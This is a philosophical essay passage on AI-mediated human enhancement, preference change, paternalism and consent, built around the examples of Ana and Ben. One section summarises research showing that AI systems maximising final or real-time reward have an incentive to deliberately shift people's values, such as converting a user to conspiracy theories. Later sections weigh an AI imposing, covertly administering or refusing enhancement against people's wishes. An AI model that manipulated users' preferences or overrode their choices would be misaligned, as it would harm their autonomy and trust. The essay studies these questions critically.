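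Fekete suggests judging such a change as it goes along. What a person learns from each step should inform both the next intervention and the standard for choosing it, and disagreements between her earlier and later judgments should stay open for reconsideration. She may refuse to continue at any point. This suits people who don't yet know what they want, and it is close to Callard's account of aspiration. But by the fourth stage, Ana has already been through three changes, each of which may have slightly moved the standards she uses to reconsider. Fekete acknowledges that this feedback can't establish that her choices are wise. A written record of what she thought at the start would at least let her see how far her views had moved, whether or not it should bind her.

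### The same problem in the mathematics of AI

AI alignment methods usually assume that what people want stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

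Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her reward function *R*θ depends on θ, and the system's actions can change θ. The same step may therefore have different rewards in two states of mind, and the model has no rule for which one should count. Ana's situation is what Carroll and colleagues call "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

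In one published example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates exposure at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them at each moment would get −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three exposures, so it would convert him. A system that uses only his initial ratings would leave him alone. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he started to change his mind.

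Judging changes by a person's initial ratings doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave his values alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons and leave Bob's ratings unchanged, many people will think the system helped him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example, and conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the mathematics.

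They compare eight possible objectives. Applied to Ana, five of them would tell the AI the following:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | 30% risk | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Ana's now | Enhance | Don't enhance |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | Enhance | Enhance |
| Real-time reward | Ana's at each moment | Enhance | Enhance |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana's at each moment, but her values must develop as they would have without the AI | Don't enhance | Don't enhance |
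| ParetoUD | Every Ana she could become, and none may do worse by her own ratings than if the AI did nothing | Probably enhance | Don't enhance |

The "probably" is there because we aren't told how an Ana without faith would rate being enhanced with faith. If she would rate it at least 19, ParetoUD permits the 30 per cent risk. Of the other three objectives, one uses the values she would have developed anyway, one looks only one step ahead, and one picks a single set of values as correct.

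Carroll and colleagues find that every objective has a serious fault. Some can lead the system to influence people in ways they wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, is one of the cautious ones. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because some version of him objects to anything else.

The final-reward and real-time objectives would give an AI a reason to pursue the loss of Ana's faith as a goal, rather than treat it as a side effect. At a 30 per cent risk of that loss, her expected later rating is (0.70 × 80) + (0.30 × 90) = 83. If the loss is certain, it is 90. An AI scored on how satisfied people end up would therefore do better by making the loss more likely. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't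 go back to the first. If influencing the person leads to a higher long-run average reward than the system can get otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence her. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can make the system overlook long-term harm, as when a website gains clicks today from headlines that reduce readers' trust over time.

These examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the system knows exactly how the person will change. This makes the result more troubling, because the conflict remains even without any uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends and children whose values are changing, even without a theory of how to do it, and an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

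### Tests for a legitimate change of values

Later work tries to specify which influences are acceptable instead of choosing one set of ratings. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that AI systems will shape what people want in any case. They propose five limits on this influence. The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the result on reflection. It should limit the size and speed of its influence. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

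Some of these limits would protect Ana, but two have gaps. The test of reflective endorsement uses her preferences at the end of the process, so she passes it at 90 against 40 even if the enhancement produced her endorsement. The limit on influence compares her average expected preferences with and without the AI. By that measure, a 30 per cent chance of losing her faith completely counts the same as certainly losing 30 per cent of its strength, though Ana might find the second much easier to accept. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as a starting point and acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

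A more direct test is whether the person changes for reasons she can follow. Like Christman's test of autonomy, it separates the two ways Ana might lose her faith. If an argument persuaded her, she could explain why she had changed her mind, and a priest or a friend could try to answer her. If a stage of the enhancement dulled her response to prayer, she would have no reason to give. The dulling would also have the same effect whether or not God exists, so her loss of faith would be no evidence about the question she cares about.

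This test is too strict if it requires every new value to come from an argument. People fall in love, and parents become devoted to a new baby, without being persuaded by arguments. These changes usually leave a person able to describe what she now values and to notice if she was wrong about it. The test can allow them if it requires instead that she be able to understand and examine the change as it happens. An enhancement complicates even this, because Ana might be able to follow the decisive argument only after the AI had improved her reasoning. She could still ask to see each step and put the argument to people who haven't had the enhancement.

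A legitimate change should also leave a person open to correction, so that she can still hear the case for her old values and be persuaded by it if it is good. Bob fails this test if his theories teach him to treat every critic as part of the plot. Ana could fail it less obviously. With her response to prayer dulled, she could read every book in favour of religion and still lack the experience that had once persuaded her. A person might pass this test and still be unable to undo the physical procedure, because reconsidering a value is different from restoring the brain to an earlier state.

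The third test uses the person's own views about how she should change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, go beyond Frankfurt's second-order desires to "preference-change preferences", which concern how a person comes to want something. A smoker who wants to be rid of her craving may want to lose it through willpower rather than a hidden drug. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that covert influence threatens autonomy because it leaves people with preferences whose origins they can't understand.

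Ana's single rating of 10 hides a preference of this kind. Suppose the two ways of losing her faith are equally likely, and that she rates losing it through argument at 20 and through a dulled response to prayer at 0. These average 10, so accepting is still worth 59. Now suppose the AI redesigns the stage so that it no longer dulls anything. Her risk falls to 15 per cent, all of it through argument, and the expected value rises to

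(0.85 × 80) + (0.15 × 20) = 71.

The AI has found a better offer by asking how the person wants to change as well as what they want to become. Carroll and colleagues recognise that their model can represent preferences about how a change happens only indirectly, because its reward functions don't assign a value to the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding such values would help the model capture personal autonomy.

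Pettigrew objects to relying on preferences about preferences because they tend to change along with the rest. After losing her faith, Ana may also be glad of the way she lost it. The AI can answer this objection by asking her beforehand which methods are acceptable and keeping to her answer. Her earlier self then controls how she may change, and her later self remains free to judge the result. This division seems fair because the earlier Ana knows what it is to be argued with or drugged, even though she doesn't know what it is like to live without God.

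None of these tests is enough alone. A persuasive AI could lead Ana to her new values by choosing, from thousands of reasons she could follow, the ones that would produce them. It could also have shaped her views about which methods are acceptable. The safeguards on persuasion are needed here too, most of all for questions about her values.

### Authenticity

People often put the worry more simply by saying that the enhanced person would no longer be herself. The bioethicist Carl Elliott gave a well-known version in the 1990s, when many people were taking the antidepressant Prozac. He said it would worry him if the drug changed his personality, even for the better, because the new personality wouldn't be his. On this view, authenticity means being true to a self one already has.

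David DeGrazia disagrees in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), arguing that people partly create themselves and that a change can be authentic if it comes from a person's own values. A shy woman who takes a drug because she has long wanted to be more outgoing is carrying out her own project. It would be odd to call her shyness her true self if she had never wanted it.

DeGrazia's view is more plausible as a general account, since otherwise nobody could authentically overcome a bad temper. On this view, Ana's better memory would be authentic because she chose it for reasons of her own, but losing her faith would not be part of any project of hers, although she accepted the risk. If she lost it through arguments she examined for herself, she might later make the loss her own. Elliott's worry is more convincing if she lost it because her response to prayer was dulled, a change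 she neither wanted nor took part in.

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people which enhancing drugs they would be willing to take. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as feeling comfortable with other people, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers have found that people regard moral character and personality as most central to the self.

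This pattern fits the idea that people protect their values more carefully than their abilities. It might also mislead Ana, because most people would classify the enhancement offered to her as a change to memory and reasoning, the category they worry about least, and might not look for an effect on her religion. This gives the AI another reason to tell her plainly about that effect.

The reluctance also depends on how the enhancement is described. When Riis and colleagues used advertising lines that described a drug as enabling people to be who they are, rather than as enhancing them, people no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. An AI trying to persuade Ana to accept could tell her that the five stages would help her become more fully herself. She would have little chance of checking this claim, and if she lost her faith, she would probably come to agree with the claim.

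That agreement would be weak evidence, because people's sense of what is central to them depends partly on what they approve of. According to the encyclopedia, people see a change as more drastic when they don't want it, perhaps because they expect their future selves to be improvements. Ana would now say that losing her faith would mean losing herself, but afterwards she might call it growing up. To find out whether the change was authentic, the AI would have to look at how it came about and whether she had any part in it.

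## Paternalism: withholding, urging and imposing enhancement

Neither Ana's present judgment nor her later one can settle whether the enhancement would be good for her, so an AI that knows far more than she does might decide to settle the matter itself. That would be paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives Gerald Dworkin's definition, on which one party acts paternalistically towards another if three conditions hold:

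- What it does, or fails to do, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- It acts without that person's consent.
- It acts only because it believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejected paternalism towards competent adults, holding that others may interfere with their liberty only to prevent harm to someone else. In his essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin sets Mill's principle beside the opposite view of General Hershey, who ran the American military draft. Hershey did not want to leave it to a man to decide "whether he wants to get smarter, more healthy or more honest".

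Many philosophers take a position between these two. Suppose a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. On this view, when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, others may give him information and point out flaws in his reasoning, but they must respect the voluntary choice he then makes.

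### Four things the AI could do

The AI could withhold an offer, delay it, urge it or impose it. Each of these can be harmless or a serious wrong, depending on the details:

| Act | Not paternalism | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The AI has nothing ready to offer | It says nothing while Ana is too upset to think | It says nothing because it expects her to choose badly |
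| Delaying | Ana asked for time | It waits until she can explain the risks | It waits until she loses interest |
| Urging | It gives Ben reasons he can examine | It insists that he hear one correction before he answers | It misleads him or wears him down |
| Imposing | It acts to protect other people | Very hard to justify while Ben can talk | It enhances him because he would be better off |

Withholding an offer leaves Ana as she was, but it can still be paternalistic, depending on what the AI owes her. The encyclopedia counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to that information. But it also describes a father who distrusts one child's judgment and leaves that child's share of his money to another child to manage. This doesn't seem to interfere with anyone's liberty, because the first child had no legal claim to the money. If Ana relies on the AI for advice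 about her mind, its silence is more like that of a doctor who hides a treatment than that of an inventor she has never met, who owes her nothing.

Whether a delay is soft or hard depends on what would end it. If the AI will go ahead once Ana can explain the permanent stages in her own words, she largely controls how long she waits. But if it keeps raising new things for her to think about, it is refusing her without saying so.

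The AI does not limit Ben's liberty by giving him reasons, even forcefully. Nudges are harder to classify. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call their approach "libertarian paternalism" because it steers people towards their own goals without removing any options. In one of their examples, an employer enrols all its workers in a pension plan and lets them opt out, a practice that has raised savings. An AI could likewise schedule everyone's first stage and let people cancel. Ben would have the same options as before, but if he never opened the message, his memory would be changed, and his silence does not authorise that. A default would be acceptable for something smaller, such as a yearly reminder that the offer is still open.

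Soft paternalism gives almost no support to imposing enhancement. Holding the man back from the bridge leaves him able to cross or stay once someone finds an interpreter and asks what he wants. Enhancing Ben to find out whether his refusal was voluntary would take away his option of remaining unenhanced before anyone knew the answer.

"Weak" paternalism gives more support to imposing enhancement than its name suggests. A weak paternalist accepts people's ends but may interfere with the means they choose. For example, if someone really values safety above convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seat belt. Suppose Ben's great ambition is to finish a history of his village, and a better memory would help, but he refuses enhancement. A weak paternalist could let the AI enhance him anyway. But Ben may want to write the book with the mind he has, in which case his refusal is part of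 his end and not a mistake about the means. The AI might need to ask him why he refuses.

### The case for overriding a refusal

Suppose Ben understands the offer and voluntarily refuses it. Arguments for overriding his refusal appeal either to his own good or to other people's safety. We should distinguish these arguments because Mill's principle allows only the second.

Mill's view that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery gives the AI more reason to hesitate over Ana's permanent stages than to impose anything on Ben for his own good. The encyclopedia interprets this view as restricting a person's autonomy now to preserve it in the long run. The AI might argue that Ben's refusal also reduces his autonomy in the long run, but he can accept next year if the offer stays open, whereas a slave can't change his mind.

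Compulsory enhancement might also be defended on the grounds that everyone would agree to it in advance. People who know they are prone to depression might agree to let others briefly prevent them from killing themselves, to find out whether they are ill. Perhaps people who know they tend to fear change would likewise agree to compulsory enhancement. But the agreement about suicide is plausible because the interference is short and protects the person's own judgment. Permanent changes would also need the agreement of people whose objection has nothing to do with fear, such as a believer who does not want to risk her faith.

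The appeal to other people's safety is stronger, and it is not paternalistic. Since 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that humanity needs moral enhancement, meaning biological changes to people's attitudes, motives or dispositions that make them behave better. Parker Crutchfield, in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, restates their argument roughly as follows:

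1. "Ultimate harm" would kill everyone or make life not worth living, so the cost of failing to prevent it is indefinitely high.
2. Technology and cognitive enhancement are making it possible for a single malicious person to cause ultimate harm.
3. Only the moral enhancement of everyone can prevent it.
4. The enhancement would be safe and effective.
5. So moral enhancement should be compulsory.

Crutchfield assumes the third and fourth premises for the sake of argument, and accepts that no existing method is safe and effective enough.

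Some invented figures show why the argument requires everyone to take part. Suppose ten million people are able to destroy civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year. The risk is then about 1 per cent a year, and over a century it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a perfect moral enhancement reached a random 99 per cent of these people, the risk over the century would fall to about 1 per cent. But if the programme relied on volunteers, and the people who stayed away accounted for half the risk, the risk would fall only to 39 per cent. Crutchfield makes the same point without figures, arguing that the people to worry about are those with no interest in becoming morally better.

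If cognitive enhancement makes people more dangerous, Ana becomes more dangerous by accepting it, but the argument gives the AI no reason to improve Ben's memory against his will, since refusing doesn't make him more dangerous. The argument might give the AI a reason to offer Ana cognitive enhancement only if she also accepts moral enhancement, though she could still turn down both. Persson and Savulescu would presumably want to morally enhance Ben too, since modern technology already gives unenhanced people dangerous powers.

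Crutchfield compares compulsory moral enhancement with quarantine. Doctors may isolate a patient whose disease could infect others, but not one whose disease harms only himself, which fits Mill's harm principle. However, quarantine restricts where a person can go and leaves him able to object, while moral enhancement could also change whether he objects.

### Whether compulsory enhancement should be secret

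Crutchfield adds that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. In an open programme, children would receive the enhancement from a doctor, much as they receive vaccines, and it would go on their medical records. In a covert programme, they would receive it along with their vaccines, but nobody would tell them or their parents. The administrators could also put it in the water supply.

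Crutchfield judges both programmes by values from public health ethics. The covert programme would be more useful because fewer people would escape it, and it would restrict liberty less because nobody would be fined or imprisoned for refusing. It would also be more equal and fairer, since rich people could not avoid enhancement by paying fines. Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is more transparent and may be better for solidarity and trust. But covert enhancement might protect authenticity, because people who don't know where their new values came from can embrace them as their own.

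The claims about liberty and authenticity are hard to accept. John Locke described a man who is happy to stay in a room and doesn't know that someone has locked the door. He still isn't free to leave. Likewise, the covert programme gives nobody the chance to refuse, so it needs no penalties for refusing. And if people could make values their own by not knowing where they came from, the most skilful brainwashing would be the least objectionable. Christman's test of autonomy avoids this result because it depends on whether the person would have resisted the change if she had seen it happening.

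Alexander Zambrano has also objected that the covert programme fails the usual conditions for restricting liberty and undermines autonomy more than the open one. Crutchfield rejects both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). But Crutchfield acknowledges that someone who accepts the original argument that compulsory enhancement should be covert, but is sure that covert enhancement is wrong, can conclude that moral enhancement should not be compulsory.

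### Freedom, standards and publicity

The philosopher John Harris objects that compulsory moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing right if one can't do otherwise. Thomas Douglas replies that an enhancement could remove obstacles to good behaviour, such as a racist aversion, without making bad behaviour impossible. Persson and Savulescu add that someone given stronger motives to do right is no less free than a virtuous person who already has them.

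These replies show that a morally enhanced person could still be free, but not that anyone may impose the enhancement. Ben might act freely for the rest of his life and still have had no say in a change to his character. Vojin Rakić, who supports moral enhancement, thinks it should be voluntary for a related reason, and counts the loss of free will as a form of ultimate harm. That seems exaggerated if the alternative is everyone's death, but even a much smaller loss of freedom would need a strong justification.

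A compulsory programme also needs a standard of good character, and people disagree about what that is. David DeGrazia thinks people with reasonable moral views would agree on some faults, including sadism, prejudice, weak will and a lack of empathy. This is plausible, but people who agree that a trait is a fault may still disagree about how much of it to remove. Aggression is a fault in a pub argument but may be useful to someone defending a child. If the AI chose how much to remove from everyone and got it slightly wrong, the people most likely to notice would be those whose moral sense it had not altered, but a compulsory programme would have altered everyone's.

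Secrecy would make mistakes even harder to find. The public health frameworks that Crutchfield uses call for transparency and public justification, which Crutchfield weighs against the other values. But outsiders also need transparency to find out whether a programme is useful, fair or safe. If the secret enhancement harmed one child in a thousand, that child's doctor would not know what to look for. Crutchfield suggests that a 50 per cent chance of ultimate harm would be enough to justify starting the programme and that a 0.1 per cent chance would not, but nobody outside a secret programme could check the estimate. If people learned that the AI was willing to alter them secretly for good reasons, Ana could no longer trust what it told her about the five stages.

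The appeal to other people's safety is perhaps most persuasive in criminal justice, where some of the people involved have already harmed others. Even there, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has recommended that states prohibit compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology, as well as its use for social control. His report of 27 August 2026 covers brain-based lie detection and neuromodulation (altering the activity of the nervous system), according to the trade publication Inside BCI (2026). Any permitted use would need free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable consent, which states should examine rigorously because justice settings are coercive. The recommendations don't bind governments and don't cover enhancement outside justice systems. But if a convicted criminal should be able to refuse changes to his brain, it is hard to see why Ben, who has done nothing wrong, should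 not.

### Whether the enhanced Ben would thank the AI

The AI might answer that Ben himself would agree with it once enhanced. He would be grateful, and because he would reason better than he does now, he would also be a better judge of his own life.

The enhancement might have caused Ben's gratitude, which would make that gratitude poor evidence. But even if the enhanced Ben has good reasons to be glad of his new mind, he could still resent how he got it. If a thief stole Ben's savings, doubled them by betting on a horse and returned the money, Ben might be pleased to be richer, but he still would not have given the thief permission to bet. With his better reasoning, he might even see more clearly that the AI had wronged him.

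### Coherent extrapolated volition and ideal advisers

The AI could ask what Ben would want now if he knew more and thought better, instead of predicting his gratitude. Yudkowsky (2004) made a well-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Handing Fred box A would not really help him.

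Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity. In his proposal, a powerful AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, which the AI would replace if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else.

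He uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If Ben refuses because he thinks the first stage requires surgery, but would accept at once if told it is a pill, the distance is short. If he would accept only after years of study, the distance is medium, and if no explanation would make sense to him, it is long. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. It is large if Ben would accept after reading some books but refuse after reading others. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when Ben would want the enhancement if he didn't have it and regret it if he did.

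Yudkowsky wants an extrapolated "do this" to lose force much faster than an extrapolated "don't do that" as distance and spread increase. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. By this principle, if the AI predicts that a much wiser Ben would choose enhancement, it has little reason to impose it on him. It has more reason to warn Ana if it predicts that a much wiser Ana would regret the permanent stages. Yudkowsky was unsure whether to build this caution into the AI's starting design.

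Yudkowsky also thinks that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere. He adds that different precautions apply to a very powerful AI, which might predict someone much better than their friends can but could also do much more damage by interfering.

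Moral philosophers have developed similar "ideal-adviser" theories, on which a person's good is roughly what she would choose for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her (summarised in Norlin 1995). In Peter Railton's version, her good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. For example, a fully informed Ben would not need a map, but he would want the actual Ben to carry one. Similarly, an enhanced Ben might enjoy his own life and still advise the present Ben to refuse enhancement, perhaps because the transition would be hard on his family.

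Connie Rosati argues that a fully informed self has no authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that theories granting this authority identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Ben might admire people who manage with the minds they were born with, even if most of his other motives favour enhancement. Beaulieu replies that we can count a person's ideals among her motives. This seems reasonable, but Ben's adviser would then have to take his ideal into account, and might well tell him to refuse enhancement.

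Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that an adviser would need to know many different lives from experience, and knowing some of them can make it impossible to know others. Someone who had lived a hundred other lives could not experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else does. Similarly, an adviser who had been an atheist, a Buddhist and a Catholic would know a great deal about religion but might be unable to pray as Ana does.

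The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds ideal-adviser theories attractive, doubts that they give one correct answer. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, and it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

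Other routes to full information might produce advisers who disagree with this one, perhaps because they read the same books in a different order. Asking which route the ideal self would endorse doesn't help, because brainwashing can also produce someone who endorses having been brainwashed. Carlsmith concludes that these imagined selves can advise him, but that he has to decide which of them to trust. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem with his idea of spread. He wants the AI to leave options open when it can't predict what people would want, which in Ben's case means leaving him alone.

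### What hypothetical consent can guide

An appeal to Ben's ideal self may still be paternalistic. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe) distinguishes paternalism that relies on a standard within the person's own outlook, including his "true" or "ideal" self, from paternalism that relies on a standard outside it. Appealing to Ben's ideal self may give the AI a better reason for overriding him than appealing only to its own values, but the AI would still be overriding him.

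Hypothetical consent from an adult who can answer is either unnecessary or too weak to serve as permission. When the AI can reliably predict what Ben would agree to, it can usually just ask him. If it thinks he would accept once he knew that the first stage is a pill, it can tell him that. If he then says yes, it has his actual consent, and if he says no, its prediction was wrong. Asking won't help when the predicted wish is too distant to explain to him, but the AI has least reason to trust those predictions.

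Hypothetical consent can still guide which enhancements the AI develops, which facts it mentions first and when it raises the subject again. The AI might spend ten years on research because it predicts that people would want the result. Ben can still say no to all of this, and the AI needs his actual consent before it changes his brain. The separate rules described earlier apply to people who lack the capacity to answer.

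### Refusing someone who wants enhancement

An AI could also fail to respect autonomy by refusing to help. Suppose Ana has understood the risks, waited a month, and talked to Ben and her priest. She then asks for all five stages. The AI refuses because it thinks her faith is worth more than a better memory.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two liberal arguments against paternalism that would apply here. One is that permitting paternalism tends to have worse results in the long run than ruling it out. The other is that paternalism violates a right to autonomy, whatever its results. The argument from results is weaker if the AI's predictions are nearly always right, but the argument from rights is unaffected. Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. Adults already climb dangerous mountains and join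 silent religious orders, although their families may think them foolish.

Ana's ratings also favour supplying the enhancement, by 59 to 50. If the AI turned away a hundred people with the same ratings and risk, it would save about thirty of them from losing 40 points each but deny the other seventy a gain of 30 points each. If the AI refused because it values faith more than Ana does, it would override her ends, which the encyclopedia calls strong paternalism. If her risk were high enough that her ratings favoured refusing, she might not notice, so the AI should show her the calculation and ask whether the ratings still reflect what she wants.

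Still, a right to take a risk does not necessarily include a right to someone else's help. A surgeon can decline to perform a dangerous cosmetic operation without preventing the patient from going elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred orders it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. This is persuasive when the wish is fatal and Fred doesn't understand it, but much less so in Ana's case, because she understands the risk and is not risking her life.

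The AI's reasons for refusing also matter, because some don't require it to overrule Ana's judgment about her own good. It might doubt that she has decided freely, fear that enhanced people would endanger others, or be unwilling to cause a serious harm itself, as the surgeon is.

Even a reasonable refusal is harder to defend if the AI is the only supplier. The surgeon's patient can look for another surgeon. If nobody else can provide the enhancement, the AI's refusal has the same effect as a legal ban, except that nobody voted on it and Ana can't appeal. The AI should at least tell Ana that the enhancement exists and why it won't provide it. If sharing the method would not endanger other people, the AI could let others offer the enhancement. It could also provide the three reversible stages and decline only the permanent ones, so that Ana could ask again after living with the first three.

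## How fast enhancement should proceed

If the AI provides only the three reversible stages for now, someone has to decide how long Ana should live with them before she asks for the rest. Waiting would let the AI learn about side effects, give Ana time to get used to each change and judge it, and let the people around her adjust. Of these three reasons for waiting, only Ana's own need for time is mainly about autonomy.

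Waiting for side effects to appear mostly protects her health. It also improves her consent, because she can't weigh a risk that nobody has discovered. She could still knowingly accept an unknown risk, as volunteers in early drug trials do. She wouldn't need to wait herself if a thousand people had gone through the five stages ten years earlier, because the AI could learn most of what it needed from them.

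Only Ana can get used to her new memory, and she needs time to use it at work, in church and in arguments with Ben. Without that time, she would be authorising the fourth stage with a mind she had hardly used.

Giving society time to adjust protects other people. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest that widespread enhancement might require new school curricula and harder games, and might cause friction between enhanced children and their parents. They think these problems are easy to overstate, since society goes through them once and keeps the benefits. Slowing Ana down for other people's sake also restricts her autonomy, so the AI would have to show that a faster pace would harm them. Excellent memories might disrupt the school system if ten million people had them, but not if only one teacher did.

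### What a wait can catch

Drug developers already go slowly to find side effects. In a common design for first trials of cancer drugs, three patients take a low dose. If none of them has a severe reaction within a few weeks, three more take a higher dose. If one does, three more take the same dose, and if two or more do, the doctors stop raising it. This procedure detects harm that is common, severe and quick to appear. If a reaction affects one patient in ten, there is a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that none of the three will have it. A trial of a few weeks also cannot detect a reaction that takes five years to appear, however many patients take part.

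The time between treating one person and the next matters too. In 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men a few minutes apart. All six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited a day after dosing the first man, they would probably have spared the other five.

A cooling-off period guards against decisions made under pressure or in a passing mood. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner from a doorstep salesman in the European Union usually has at least 14 days to cancel. That gives the buyer time to check her bank balance after the salesman has left, but nobody learns anything about the vacuum cleaner's safety in that time.

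Ana would need both a cooling-off period between agreeing to the first stage and undergoing it, and a period of observation afterwards. She can't find out what that stage will do to her faith by reconsidering it for a month, and a year of monitoring can't show whether she agreed to it under pressure.

Even long observation can mislead. *Wisdom of Nature*, a paper on what evolution can teach people who want to enhance themselves, notes that health authorities, often relying on large trials, have promoted drugs and therapies that later turned out to be harmful. The data behind enhancements are usually much weaker.

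### Moderate and radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is more concerned with how far enhancement goes than with how fast. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts some moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. His examples include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and living for a thousand years. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) places him between bioconservatives, who oppose all enhancement, and radical transhumanists, who welcome all of it.

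Agar accepts that radically enhanced scientists might cure cancer, but he objects that people would lose things they value for their own sake. A chess player with a copy of Deep Blue in her head could match the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, but she would miss what Kasparov got from years of becoming good at chess. Agar therefore judges enhancements by human standards, and denies that a bigger gain in ability is always worth more.

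He also fears "transformative change", which *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) defines as change that significantly alters how much someone values her experiences or achievements. The paper argues that too much enhancement threatens people's relationships. If Ana came to think a hundred times faster than Ben, she might find their conversations unbearably slow. She could make friends among the enhanced, but they might not make up for losing Ben, just as few parents would say that the ten children Job has later in the Bible made up for the ten he lost.

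The reviewer finds much of this too speculative, arguing that extraordinarily clever people might still find problems hard enough to interest them, and that someone in the eighteenth century might have condemned the abilities computers now give us as radical enhancement. The comparison with computers is not very close, since we can switch them off and talk to our families. But parents enjoy the company of toddlers despite the large difference in cognitive ability, and the reviewer is right that nobody knows how large a change would have to be before it damaged a relationship.

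Agar's distinction also doesn't limit the total change if people move in small steps. Suppose each stage improves Ana's memory by 20 per cent, which seems moderate. Her memory would be about 2.5 times as good as it was originally after five stages (1.2⁵), and more than six times as good after ten. Because each stage raises the level that is "currently possible", an AI that compared each stage only with the one before could improve her memory enormously without ever offering a radical enhancement.

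Some philosophers would spread the steps of enhancement over generations, so that no adult goes through a radical change. This would protect people from losing their values, but parents would have to make some of the choices for their children. It also offers little to Ana, who wants a better memory in her own lifetime.

### Why one change may disturb another

Yudkowsky argues that even modest changes call for caution, because each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. The whole arrangement evolved under a narrow range of conditions, so we can't expect it to keep working outside that range.

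Yudkowsky uses the example of Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small piece of chromosome 7. They have difficulty with shapes and arithmetic but are often talkative and extremely sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes this partly to the frontal cortex, which is roughly its normal size while regions at the back of the brain are smaller. Its signals may therefore override those of other regions more often than they should. If Deacon is right, a region can change a person's character merely by being large relative to its neighbours, and enlarging it in a healthy person might have similar effects. His explanation is uncertain, however, and a reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people with the syndrome may talk well because they are able to practise talking.

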